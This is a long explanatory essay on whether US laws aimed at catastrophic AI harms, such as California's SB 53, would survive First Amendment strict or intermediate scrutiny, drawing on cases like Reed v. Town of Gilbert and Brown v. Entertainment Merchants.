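# Whether laws to prevent catastrophic AI harms could survive strict or intermediate scrutiny

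## The constitutional tests and the safety duties they would be applied to

The First Amendment to the United States Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Legislatures can still pass laws that burden speech, but if someone challenges such a law in court, the government has to justify the burden under a standard test. Strict scrutiny, the harder test to pass, is for laws that apply to speech because of its topic, idea or message. Intermediate scrutiny is easier to pass and is for laws that burden speech without regard to its content.

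Since 2025 these tests have mattered to a new class of law. California enacted SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the nation. Laws of this kind aim to prevent disasters that have not happened, for example a biological attack planned with a chatbot's help. A developer could object that a safety duty burdens its own speech, or its users' freedom to read what a model produces. If a court agreed, the government would have to justify that burden with evidence about future harms. Nobody yet knows how much evidence a court would require, or when it would trust the government's estimate.

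Scholars disagree about whether AI outputs are protected speech. Peter Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), argues that when a chatbot writes something, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating, because the system has no rights, its developer has no particular message in mind, and its user is asking for something new. Users would keep some protection as listeners, under less demanding tests. Corbin Barthold takes the opposite view in *AI + 1A* (2026), a paper from the think tank TechFreedom. He relies on the public's right to receive information, which the Supreme Court has upheld even for Communist propaganda mailed from China, and on the editorial choices developers make when they select training data and set guardrails. He predicts that most current proposals will fail strict scrutiny, though he has in mind bans on AI companions for minors and on expert advice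 from chatbots, not rules about weapons. Salib says some narrowly drawn safety rules might pass the strictest tests even if he is wrong about outputs. So even if a law burdens protected speech, a court would still have to decide whether the burden is justified.

### How a challenge runs

A company can challenge a law in court before being fined under it. In 2023 Texas passed H.B. 1181, which required certain commercial websites with sexual material to check that their visitors were adults. A trade association for the pornography industry, several companies and a performer sued the state attorney general, who could seek penalties of up to $10,000 a day. They asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops officials from enforcing a law while the lawsuit goes on. To get one, plaintiffs have to show, among other things, that they are likely to win the lawsuit. The district court granted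 the injunction, an appeals court lifted it, and the Supreme Court decided the case in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025).

The other route is to break the law and raise the First Amendment as a defence. Few frontier developers would choose it if they could get an injunction first.

Courts ordinarily presume that a law is valid and require the challenger to show otherwise. But once a plaintiff shows that a law burdens protected speech, the government has to justify that burden, and a law that targets speech for its content is presumptively unconstitutional. The government has to meet this requirement even at the preliminary injunction stage. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the Supreme Court left in place an injunction against a federal law on online pornography because the government had not shown that the law was likely to survive strict scrutiny. The Court also noted that the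 factual record was over five years old and no longer matched the technology, and a record about AI models would become outdated much faster.

The Texas plaintiffs brought a facial challenge, asking the courts to treat the law as invalid for everyone. In an as-applied challenge, the plaintiff contests only the law's application to itself. Facial challenges are harder to win because, under *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a plaintiff has to show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. If a facial challenge to an AI safety law were filed before the law took effect, there would be no enforcement history, so the judge would have to rely on legislative findings and expert predictions. In an as-applied challenge, the judge would have evidence about a particular model, including its test results and what people had already done with it.

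### Strict and intermediate scrutiny

Under strict scrutiny, the government must prove that its law serves a compelling interest, is narrowly tailored to that interest, and is the least restrictive means of serving it.

A compelling interest is an aim important enough to justify restricting speech because of its content. Preventing mass death would surely qualify, at least in the abstract. Narrow tailoring means that the law should restrict no more speech than the aim requires. If it leaves equally dangerous speech alone, a judge may doubt that officials consider the danger so pressing. Laws often fail the requirement to use the least restrictive means. In the Texas case, the district court accepted that the state had a compelling interest in keeping pornography from minors, but ruled against it because Texas had not shown that encouraging parents to install filtering software would be less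 effective. A government that wanted to block the release of an AI model would face the same kind of question about whether testing, monitoring or partial access would work as well.

Under intermediate scrutiny, a law must advance an important interest unrelated to the suppression of speech, and it must not burden substantially more speech than necessary to further that interest. The government has to show that the law meets both requirements. The Texas websites argued that other methods would protect children better, and that children would find the same material on sites the law did not cover. The Supreme Court answered that intermediate scrutiny does not require the government to use the least restrictive means or to address every source of the harm at once.

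Rational-basis review is less demanding than either test and applies to laws that restrict only unprotected speech, such as fraud or incitement, or no speech at all. A judge upholds such a law if any conceivable set of facts would make it reasonable.

The choice of test often decides the case, as the Texas litigation shows. The district court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law. The appeals court applied rational-basis review and let it stand, over the dissent of a judge who would have applied strict scrutiny and found that Texas had failed it. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law, six to three. The first dispute in any case about AI safety is therefore whether the law is content-based or content-neutral, and *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) supplies the rules for deciding that.

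### How often laws survive strict scrutiny

In 1972 the legal scholar Gerald Gunther wrote that strict scrutiny was "strict" in theory and fatal in fact, a line lawyers have repeated ever since. In *Fatal in Theory and Strict in Fact* (2006), Adam Winkler tested this claim by collecting the more than 4,000 published federal decisions from 1990 to 2003 that mentioned strict scrutiny, selecting those that applied it, and counting the final rulings on the merits.

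| Rulings under strict scrutiny, 1990–2003 | Laws upheld | Number of rulings |
|---|---|---|
| All constitutional rights | 30% | 459 |
| Free speech | 22% | 222 |
| Free speech, federal laws | 59% | 37 |
| Free speech, state laws | 21% | 114 |
| Free speech, local laws | 4% | 70 |

Courts applying strict scrutiny struck down most speech laws, though by no means all. The most interesting result for AI is the gap between federal and state laws, since an act of Congress would belong to the group that survived more often and California's statute to the group that survived less often. Some of that gap comes from the mix of cases. Federal courts were often reviewing restrictions on access to court records and hearings, which do not strictly limit anyone's speech, and half of those restrictions survived. Without them, the overall survival rate for speech laws drops to 18 percent. But the mix does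 not explain the whole gap, because Winkler found that federal laws also did better than state laws within the same type of restriction, including campaign rules and indecency rules. However, courts struck down all five internet indecency laws in his sample.

The figures also do not translate directly into odds for an AI statute. Winkler left out preliminary injunctions, where a challenge to a new safety law would probably get its first ruling. He also left out unpublished rulings, which he suspects would raise the survival rate. His count stops in 2003, and by then the share of laws that courts upheld each year, across all rights, had fallen from just over 40 percent in 1990–1992 to about 20 percent in 2001–2003.

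His breakdown of why laws failed may be more useful than the rates. Among the campaign speech laws that courts struck down, he could identify the reason in 57 rulings, and in 47 of those the court accepted that the government's aim was compelling but rejected the law for poor fit. The indecency cases were similar. Courts nearly always agreed that protecting children was compelling, then usually pointed to a less restrictive way of doing it. A state defending an AI law can expect little dispute that preventing pandemics is a compelling aim, and much more over whether the law would prevent one and whether a less restrictive law would be enough.

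The Supreme Court gave a much starker tally of its own cases in 2025. The majority in the Texas decision wrote that the Court had only once held that a law triggered strict scrutiny under the First Amendment and satisfied it (reprinted in the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). That case was *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), about a ban on material support for foreign terrorist organizations. Winkler's data show more laws surviving at the Supreme Court, partly because he included cases on other rights and partly because he included rulings, overruled in 2010, that upheld limits on corporate campaign spending. The official summary of the Texas decision goes further and describes strict scrutiny as working only if it is "almost always fatal in fact". After this decision, lower-court judges have less room to uphold laws under strict scrutiny than the judges in Winkler's sample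 thought they had.

Richard Fallon's *Strict Judicial Scrutiny* identifies at least three versions of strict scrutiny that judges use, so it is uncertain which one the Supreme Court will apply in a given case. A safety law might pass one version and fail another.

### The laws and the duties in them

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and legislators usually define them by some proxy for capability. California's SB 53 defines them as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties.

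The harm that the law targets is "catastrophic risk". The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer, by building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model, will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of the following:

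- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that is already publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. It also excludes lawful federal activity, and harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The exclusion for public information keeps the law away from a large body of ordinary scientific speech, and a state would want to cite this when arguing that its law fits its aim. The law is weaker on evidence of harm. In its findings, the legislature recorded a "concern" that advanced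 systems could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, but it pointed to no catastrophe that had already occurred. Whether courts defer to such predictions depends heavily on who makes them and what they are about.

Safety laws and proposals place four kinds of duty on developers, and the free speech problem differs for each. One is a duty to publish safety plans, risk assessments or incident reports. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to post their safety frameworks online.

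A testing and audit duty requires a developer to check its model for dangerous capabilities, or to let outsiders check its compliance. SB 53 contains a mild version, which requires a large developer to describe in a framework its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them, and then to comply with that framework. A stronger law would require an independent audit regardless of what the developer had written.

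An output safeguard duty requires a developer to stop its model from giving specified dangerous help, such as guiding a user through the production of a pathogen. California listed that kind of help among its catastrophic risks but let companies choose their safeguards. Salib thinks any effective safety law must include this duty, with broad limits that apply well before an output could cause a catastrophe. He accepts that breadth and early intervention count against a law under strict scrutiny, and argues that a law narrowed to survive the test would provide far less safety.

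A release restriction delays or limits access to a model, or ends access to one already in use. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) describe a full version, in which a developer needs government approval before it trains a model, publishes its weights (the numerical parameters that determine how it turns inputs into outputs) or opens access to it through an online interface. They base this scheme on the federal systems for certifying aircraft, approving drugs and licensing nuclear reactors. If the First Amendment covers AI development or outputs, they expect courts to treat the scheme as a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before publication, but to see it as an administrative kind that they would likely permit.

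One statute can contain several of these duties, and a court can strike down one provision and leave the others in force.

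## Reed v. Town of Gilbert: which safety duties would count as content-based

The Good News Community Church in Gilbert, Arizona, owned no building, so it held Sunday services in elementary schools and other places around town. Early each Saturday, members put up 15 to 20 temporary signs giving the time and place of the next service, and they took them down around midday on Sunday. Gilbert's sign code allowed such signs only from 12 hours before an event until one hour after it. The town cited the church twice and confiscated one sign. The church and its pastor, Clyde Reed, sued, and in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) the Supreme Court set out how to tell a content-based law from a content-neutral one.

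Gilbert required a permit for outdoor signs but exempted 23 categories, with limits that depended entirely on a sign's message. An "ideological" sign could be up to 20 square feet and stay up indefinitely. A "political" sign could be up to 32 square feet on some land, but only around an election. A sign directing people to a church service or another non-profit event could be up to six square feet, with no more than four on a property.

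The lower courts had upheld the code because the town did not disagree with the church's message. All nine justices voted to reverse. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for six of them, holding that a law whose text sorts speech by its message gets strict scrutiny even if the government's motive was good. A law is content-based on its face if it singles out a subject or, less obviously, if it defines the speech it regulates by function or purpose. A law with neutral wording is also content-based if the government cannot justify it without referring to what the speech says, or adopted it because officials disagreed with the message. A judge must therefore check both the text and the justification before applying intermediate scrutiny.

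Thomas rejected two arguments that a legislature might use to defend an AI law as content-neutral. A law that treats all viewpoints alike can still be content-based, so a ban on using sound trucks for political speech would be content-based even if it applied to every party. A law can also be content-based when it regulates only certain speakers, if the choice of speakers reflects a preference about content. A state that restricted what chatbots may discuss therefore could not avoid strict scrutiny by applying the rule only to the largest developers.

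Gilbert's code then failed strict scrutiny, even if the town's appearance and traffic safety were compelling interests. The town restricted small directional signs while allowing unlimited numbers of larger ideological ones, and it had no evidence that the small ones were more dangerous. Thomas suggested that a narrow rule for signs that warn of hazards might well survive. He also accepted that his approach would sometimes strike down entirely reasonable laws.

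That last point worried the three justices who agreed only with the result. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that many towns restrict signs but exempt ones reading "George Washington Slept Here" or warning of a hidden driveway. Under the majority's rule, towns would have to repeal these helpful exemptions or put up with clutter. She would have kept strict scrutiny for laws that create a realistic possibility that officials are suppressing ideas, and she thought Gilbert's code failed even "the laugh test". Justice Stephen Breyer listed ordinary rules that depend on content, including those for securities registration statements, prescription labels, airline safety briefings, and the hand-washing notices New York petting zoos must post. A published AI risk assessment is much more like a securities filing than a church sign, so his worry applies directly to laws like California's SB 53.

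Justice Samuel Alito, who joined the majority, tried to calm these fears by listing rules that would remain content-neutral, including limits on the size, location and lighting of signs and on their number per mile of road.

### Austin's billboards

Some lower courts took *Reed* to mean that a law is content-based whenever an official has to read the speech to apply it. The Supreme Court rejected this reading in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022). Austin, Texas, banned new signs that advertised anything located elsewhere, mostly billboards, and did not let owners convert existing ones to digital displays, though signs for a business on the same site could go digital. After the city refused permits to a billboard company, a federal appeals court ruled that the distinction was content-based because nobody could apply it without reading the sign. The justices called that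 "too extreme an interpretation" of their precedent.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for five justices, explained that an inspector in Austin had to read a billboard only to learn whether the thing advertised was on the same site. She compared the rule to limits on soliciting money. Officials must also hear the words to enforce those limits, but the Court has long treated them as content-neutral so long as they do not discriminate by topic or viewpoint. She also narrowed Thomas's remark about function and purpose. A legislature cannot replace an obvious topic with a proxy that achieves the same result, but a classification is not content-based merely because it considers the function or purpose of speech. The Court sent the case back for a decision under intermediate scrutiny. Thomas dissented, joined by Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett.

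Breyer joined the majority in *City of Austin* but wanted the Court to stop automatically applying strict scrutiny to content-based laws. He predicted that judges who kept the automatic rule would strike down sensible laws, quietly weaken strict scrutiny to save them, or create a patchwork of exceptions too complicated to follow.

For AI, the Austin case means that a regulator may read a sample of a model's answers, just as it may read a billboard, without making the rule content-based. The classification depends on what the regulator is looking for and on whether the substance of the answers determines what the developer is allowed to do.

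### Speech that a state calls conduct

A state defending a safety law would probably argue that the law regulates the conduct of building or releasing a dangerous product. Two rulings from 2026 make that harder to argue.

Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor in Colorado who used only conversation, challenged a state law against "conversion therapy" for minors, meaning attempts to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. The lower courts upheld the law under rational-basis review, treating it as a regulation of professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (March 31, 2026), the Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one. Gorsuch wrote that a counselor's words do not become conduct just because the state calls them a treatment, and that the question is whether the law regulates speech "in the case at hand", even if it mostly regulates something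 else. The law let Chiles support a client's gender transition but not help a client who wanted to change course. The Court held that, as applied to her, this was discrimination by viewpoint, which is worse than discrimination by topic. The Court returned the case to the lower courts without deciding whether the law could survive stricter review.

The viewpoint holding does not carry over easily to catastrophic risk, because a rule against helping anyone make a nerve agent takes no side in a public debate. Kagan, joined by Sotomayor, wrote separately that a law based on content but neutral as to viewpoint would raise "a different and more difficult question". She noted that the Court has often relaxed its review of such laws when there was no real danger that officials were censoring ideas. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the lone dissenter, would have let Colorado regulate medical treatment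 even when the treatment consists of talk. So at least three justices might accept a less demanding test for a narrow rule on weapons, but a state would need five.

In the same year the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, applied similar reasoning to that state's law on "captive audience" meetings. SB 399 barred employers from punishing workers who refused to attend a meeting held to convey the employer's opinions on religion or politics, and it defined politics to include joining a union. According to National Law Review's summary of *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta*, the state argued that the law regulated conduct. Punishing an employee is normally conduct, but the law applied only when the employer had communicated an opinion on the listed subjects. The judges therefore classified it as content-based and speaker-based, applied strict scrutiny and left an injunction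 against it in place. The decision binds the federal trial judges who would hear a challenge to SB 53 in California, and it suggests that they will consider what triggers a duty as well as the act the duty restricts.

### A burned draft card and a DVD program

Some laws that burden speech still qualify for intermediate scrutiny as regulations of conduct. The leading precedent is *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War and was convicted under a federal law against destroying draft cards. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the government wanted people to keep their cards so that the draft would run smoothly, and destroying a card hindered that whatever its owner meant by it. The *O'Brien* test, a version of intermediate scrutiny, applies to laws that aim at conduct and burden speech only incidentally.

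Gorsuch restated this route in *Chiles* with the example of an ordinance against outdoor fires. Such an ordinance may stop a protester from burning a flag, but it bans the fire, not the message. He kept a separate exception for speech integrally related to unlawful conduct, such as an offer to sell contraband. Colorado could use neither, because the conduct Chiles would have discussed with her clients was legal for them.

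*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) extended the reasoning to software. Eric Corley, who ran a hacker magazine, posted a program called DeCSS on its website that unlocked the encryption on DVDs. Film studios sued him under a 1998 copyright law that prohibits distributing such tools. A federal appeals court in New York held that computer code can be speech, since programmers read it and learn from it. But code also makes a computer do something, and the judges found that the injunction against Corley targeted that function, so they applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the injunction.

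The judges in *Corley* contrasted code with a recipe or a blueprint, which has no effect until a person understands it and decides to act on it. A program works when someone runs it, whether or not that person understands it. An AI agent that breaks into a hospital network is like DeCSS, the program at issue in that case. A chatbot's explanation of how to culture a pathogen is more like a recipe, because a person still has to read it, believe it and do the laboratory work. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers both kinds of harm. *Corley* therefore supports intermediate scrutiny much better for the parts about cyberattacks and loss of control than for the part about weapons advice.

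### The dispute over weights and outputs

In 2024 two essays in the online journal Lawfare took opposing views on where AI models fit in this scheme. Both were written in response to SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models either to certify that a model lacked certain hazardous capabilities or to take precautions against their use. Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed the bill.

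Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein defend the bill in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They point out that nobody writes or can read a model's weights, so the weights convey no person's message. They say that outputs convey no person's message either, as Salib does in his own paper. They conclude that AI systems are tools for expression, which get some protection but less than speech does, and that the bill should face intermediate scrutiny. They say it regulates the release of weights because of what the weights can do, and compare it to a ban on fires in a dry year, which would be valid even if it temporarily kept protesters from burning effigies.

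Their position has a weakness, which they partly acknowledge. They agree that a court would rightly strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticize the government. If outputs were only the product of a tool, it is hard to see why that law would be so clearly invalid. The obvious explanation is that a rule about what a tool may output can suppress ideas, just as a rule about what a person may say can, because people read the result. But then it matters what content a rule on outputs restricts, even if no human is speaking, and a ban on weapons advice needs its own justification. As a fallback, they argue that such dangerous help would probably fall within the exceptions for speech integral to crime or speech that materially assists terrorists.

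Michel Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, distinguishes the algorithms that run a model from its weights. The algorithms are instructions, and he would apply the *O'Brien* test to them. The weights are data, and in a language model they encode a large body of speech that people chose. He argues that this choice is editorial, because a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would differ from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts, and that the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Moody v. NetChoice* protects the curation of other people's speech. He thinks it doesn't matter that humans cannot read the weights, since nobody can read the pits on a compact disc either, and instrumental music is protected without having a meaning that anyone could state. He concludes that laws aimed at the size, development or distribution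 of language models must pass strict scrutiny.

Even if Paradis is right that weights are speech, his conclusion doesn't follow from that alone. The First Amendment would apply, but the level of scrutiny would depend on how the law regulates the weights. Signs are speech, yet Thomas named their size as something Gilbert could regulate neutrally. Paradis supports his view by saying that a law on the resolution of an image or the tone of a piece of music would face strict scrutiny. But in a case *Reed* discusses, the Supreme Court reviewed New York City's control of sound amplification at a city concert venue as a neutral rule, and music is no less expressive than a language model. Under *Reed*, a limit on size is content-based only if the reason for it depends on content.

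His scheme also reverses the usual classification. He would apply strict scrutiny to a threshold based on computing power, which refers to no topic. He says that laws against generating instructions for making illegal drugs, evading taxes or arranging a murder, which do refer to topics, would have support in precedent because appeals courts have applied *O'Brien* to people who distributed such instructions. He also wrote before *Chiles*, which makes it harder for a court to treat instructions as conduct when the defendant provided only words.

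Corbin Barthold of TechFreedom rests his case for protecting outputs on listeners' rights and editorial control, but his argument from *Smith v. California* (1959) applies more directly to safety duties. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made a bookseller liable for an obscene book even if he did not know what was in it. The Court reasoned that a bookseller who feared liability would stock fewer books, leaving the public with fewer to read. Barthold argues that AI companies would likewise cut back on lawful answers if the government banned certain outputs or imposed vague duties. This is a good reason to worry about a broad safeguard duty, but it does not show that a neutral duty is content-based, because intermediate scrutiny can also protect users who lose access to lawful answers.

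Courts have not resolved the dispute. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's words were speech. The parties later settled. The next large test looked likely to come from Colorado.

### xAI's suit against Colorado

Colorado's SB 24-205 addressed algorithmic discrimination, not catastrophic harm. It required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to take reasonable care against such discrimination. On April 9, 2026, before the law took effect, Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state's attorney general, Philip Weiser. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026) reports that xAI alleged the law would compel it to change the training, system prompts and outputs of its chatbot Grok to fit the state's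 positions on contested subjects. For its viewpoint claim, the company could point to the law's exemption for differential treatment meant to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. It also attacked the required disclosures about bias as compelled speech. xAI made a broader claim as well, reported in JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, that developing an AI model is itself an "expressive act".

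If judges accepted the broader claim, it would apply to safety laws too, because a duty to train a model to refuse weapons requests also changes training data and system prompts. The viewpoint claim would not extend as far. xAI argued that Colorado had taken a side in a debate about race and fairness, whereas a legislature trying to prevent pandemics is not taking a side in any comparable debate.

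No court ruled on either claim. The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side, and all the parties then asked for a pause because the legislature might change the law. A magistrate judge agreed on April 27 and suspended enforcement until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned motion for an injunction, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported. Colorado then replaced the statute with SB 26-189, which dropped many of the disputed provisions. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* noted that this could make some or all of the claims moot. By June 2026, according to LawFuel, the case was still technically open and the pause also covered the new law, with xAI's motion due 28 days after the state finished writing its rules. The suit shows how a developer will frame its challenge, but it isn't evidence that the framing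 works, because Colorado agreed to the pause and no judge had ruled against the state.

### The four duties under Reed

Most frontier AI laws begin with a threshold. SB 53 bases its thresholds on the computing power used to train a model and the developer's revenue. An official can check both without reading anything a model has produced, so they are the closest equivalent in AI law to Alito's example of a limit on sign size. The revenue threshold does single out certain speakers, but by their resources, not their opinions. A challenger would have to use the other route in *Reed* and argue that the state cannot justify the threshold without referring to content, because it regulates the largest models for what they might tell people. The state could answer that large models can also carry out cyberattacks or escape their developers' control, and that neither danger lies in what a model tells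 people. That answer would be less convincing for a law concerned only with biological weapons advice.

A duty can be content-based even if the threshold that triggers it is neutral. A duty to publish a safety framework requires a company to write about particular subjects. The Supreme Court held in 2018, in a case about notices in pregnancy clinics, that compelling speech of this kind regulates its content, so the publication duty starts out as content-based. Courts make an exception for factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech, but whether an assessment of catastrophic risk counts as uncontroversial is a separate question.

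Testing and audit duties are easier to defend. Running an evaluation is conduct, like crash-testing a car, and doesn't limit what the model can say. Many evaluations do involve asking a model dangerous questions and judging the substance of its answers, which goes further than Austin's inspectors did with billboards. But an evaluation alone doesn't restrict anyone's speech based on those answers. The duty is harder to defend if the law attaches consequences to the results, for instance by requiring the company to publish them or by blocking the release of a model that does badly.

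A duty to guard against weapons advice in a model's outputs looks content-based on any ordinary reading of *Reed*, because it applies to answers on particular subjects. Sotomayor's comparison with solicitation would not support a state's argument that the rule concerns an answer's function of giving practical help, because she approved only restrictions that did not discriminate by topic. California's exclusion for information that is already public makes the problem clearer, because an official can apply it only by comparing the model's answer with other sources.

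The state's better argument is that helping to build a biological weapon is integral to a crime. That distinguishes these safeguards from the law in *Chiles*, where the clients' goals were legal. But a safeguard has to work before anyone knows what a user intends. The same question about a virus may come from a terrorist, a vaccine researcher or a student, and most people who ask are committing no crime. The state could cite the Texas age-verification ruling, in which the Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a law defined by sexual content. Otherwise, it would need a majority to adopt Kagan's view of viewpoint-neutral laws. If the safeguard instead stops an AI agent from attacking computers, *Corley* applies and the duty should count as neutral.

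Release restrictions are the hardest to classify because the restricted act can be unrelated to content while the reason for restricting it depends on content. Publishing a file of weights looks like distributing a tool, as DeCSS was. But if the law blocks publication because the model can explain how to make a pathogen, the restriction depends on what the model would output. This differs from a fire ban, because a fire is dangerous whatever the protester means by it, whereas instructions for a weapon are dangerous only because of their meaning. The Ninth Circuit's treatment of SB 399 suggests that this difference would matter a great deal. Drafters could instead base the restriction on, for example, the model's ability to attack networks or the security of its weights against theft. The Supreme Court called the TikTok divestiture law content-neutral because Congress could justify it by the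 need to protect Americans' data from China, without reference to any video.

The breadth of a release restriction is a further argument for treating it as content-neutral. Gilbert limited church signs more tightly than political or ideological ones, whereas a release restriction blocks a model's answers on every subject and so does not shift public debate away from a disfavoured one. A judge who accepted this argument would apply intermediate scrutiny. The developer would then argue that the restriction is too broad, because it denies everyone the model's answers on harmless subjects in order to keep a few people from getting its answers about the pathogen.

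## Brown v. Entertainment Merchants: proof of an actual problem and a direct cause

If a judge finds that a safety duty is content-based, the government has to prove that the danger is real and that the restricted speech causes it. The leading decision on that requirement is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), which also concerned a California law about a new technology. The law, passed in 2005, banned the sale or rental of violent video games to minors and required an "18" label on the packaging. It covered games in which players could kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault the image of a human being, but only if the game also appealed to a morbid interest of minors, offended community standards of what is suitable for them and had no serious value for them. Sellers faced fines of up to $1,000.

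Groups representing the video game and software industries sued before the state could enforce the law, as a frontier developer probably would. Seven justices voted to strike it down, and Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for five of them. He held that games are protected speech, like books and films, and that a legislature cannot create a new category of unprotected speech by weighing the value of the speech against its social costs. A state therefore could not put a chatbot's answers outside the First Amendment just by finding them too dangerous. It would have to fit them into an existing exception, such as speech integral to a crime, or pass strict scrutiny.

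### The state's evidence

Scalia wrote that a state must identify an "actual problem" and show that restricting speech is necessary to solve it. California conceded that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors. It argued that it did not need to, because the legislature could use competing psychological studies to predict the harm. Scalia replied that under strict scrutiny the state bears the risk of uncertainty, so "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

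The studies came mainly from the psychologist Craig Anderson and a few colleagues. In one, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". In others, children felt more aggressive or made louder noises in the few minutes after playing. Scalia said that every court to consider the research had rejected it, and that nearly all of it showed correlation, which could not prove that games made children aggressive. He also thought the effects were tiny. Anderson had testified in a similar lawsuit that they were about as large as those of television violence, and he had found the same effects in children who watched Bugs Bunny cartoons, played the family game Sonic the Hedgehog or looked at a picture of a gun.

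Scalia's complaint about correlation was not entirely fair, because some of the research consisted of randomized laboratory experiments, which can show causation. His points about the size of the effects and the comparison with other media were stronger, and they matter more for AI. A model's high score on a virology exam is far from proof that it would help cause an epidemic, just as filling in a missing letter did not prove that a player would commit an assault. And if a search engine and a textbook would help a would-be attacker as much as the model does, the state has the same problem California had when research found similar effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons.

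The idea that the state bears the risk of uncertainty comes from *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000). Congress had tried to stop sexual images from leaking through scrambled cable channels into homes that had not subscribed to them. Households could already ask their cable company to block the channels, but few did. The Supreme Court considered three possible reasons: the blocking might not work well, the public might not know about it, or the leaks might not bother many people. The government lost because it could not show which was right. A state defending an AI law could face a similar problem. If no terrorist has used a model to make a pathogen, the reason might be that models help too little, that companies' safeguards work, or that very few people want to try. Only some of those explanations support a new law.

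According to Clay Calvert and Matthew Bunker (2013), in *An Actual Problem in First Amendment Jurisprudence*, the video game case was the first free speech decision in which the Court used the phrase "direct causal link". The phrase soon reappeared in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), where the Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals. The lead opinion faulted the government for having no evidence that such lies lowered the public's regard for real medals. Chief Justice John Roberts joined that opinion, though he had not joined Scalia's in the video game case.

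### Laws that cover too little or too much

California's law would have failed even with better studies, because it did not fit its aim. It was underinclusive, meaning it left alone speech that would cause the same harm. It restricted games but not cartoons, films or books, and it let a child have any game that a parent, aunt or uncle approved. Scalia said that leaving out other media was enough on its own to defeat the law, because it raised the suspicion that officials disliked a particular kind of speaker.

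A law is overinclusive if it restricts speech that does not cause the harm it targets. California said its law helped parents, but the law also stopped purchases by children whose parents did not mind. The industry already had its own age ratings, and shops refused to sell adult-rated games to most unaccompanied minors, though about one in five could still buy them. Scalia wrote that the state has no compelling interest in "each marginal percentage point" of progress towards its goal.

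A law limited to frontier models does not cover smaller models, search engines or libraries. If a smaller model gives an attacker the same help, the threshold resembles California's decision to regulate violent video games but not cartoons. If only the largest models give that help, the threshold matches the danger. SB 53's exclusion for publicly available information helps the state's case. But a threshold based on computing power could become outdated as developers learn to build equally capable models with less of it.

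Overinclusion is harder to avoid, because a safeguard will also block some legitimate researchers. A state would need to explain why an alternative such as verified access for laboratories would not reduce that burden. Developers that already publish safety policies and block dangerous requests would also compare themselves to the games industry and argue that the law fills only a small gap. The state could reply that one failure in a thousand matters much more for a pathogen than for a video game. Scalia's remark about marginal percentage points assumed a harm that gets a little worse with each extra sale, whereas a single safeguard failure could lead to a pandemic.

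### Alito and Breyer

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Roberts, agreed that the law was invalid, but only because it was vague. California had borrowed its wording from an obscenity law, and he thought Americans had no shared standard for which violent entertainment appeals to a "deviant or morbid interest". He would have left open whether a better-drafted law could survive. A duty to prevent "dangerous" answers would be similarly vague. SB 53's definition is much more precise because it gives figures for deaths and property damage and lists weapons.

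Alito also criticized Scalia's approach to new technology. He thought judges should try to understand a technology before treating it as the same as an older one, and should not hastily dismiss legislators who may be better able to assess it. He warned that Scalia's opinion might require evidence that "may not be realistically obtainable given the nature of the phenomenon". Such evidence would be even harder to obtain for engineered pandemics, since nobody can run an experiment in which volunteers try to start one.

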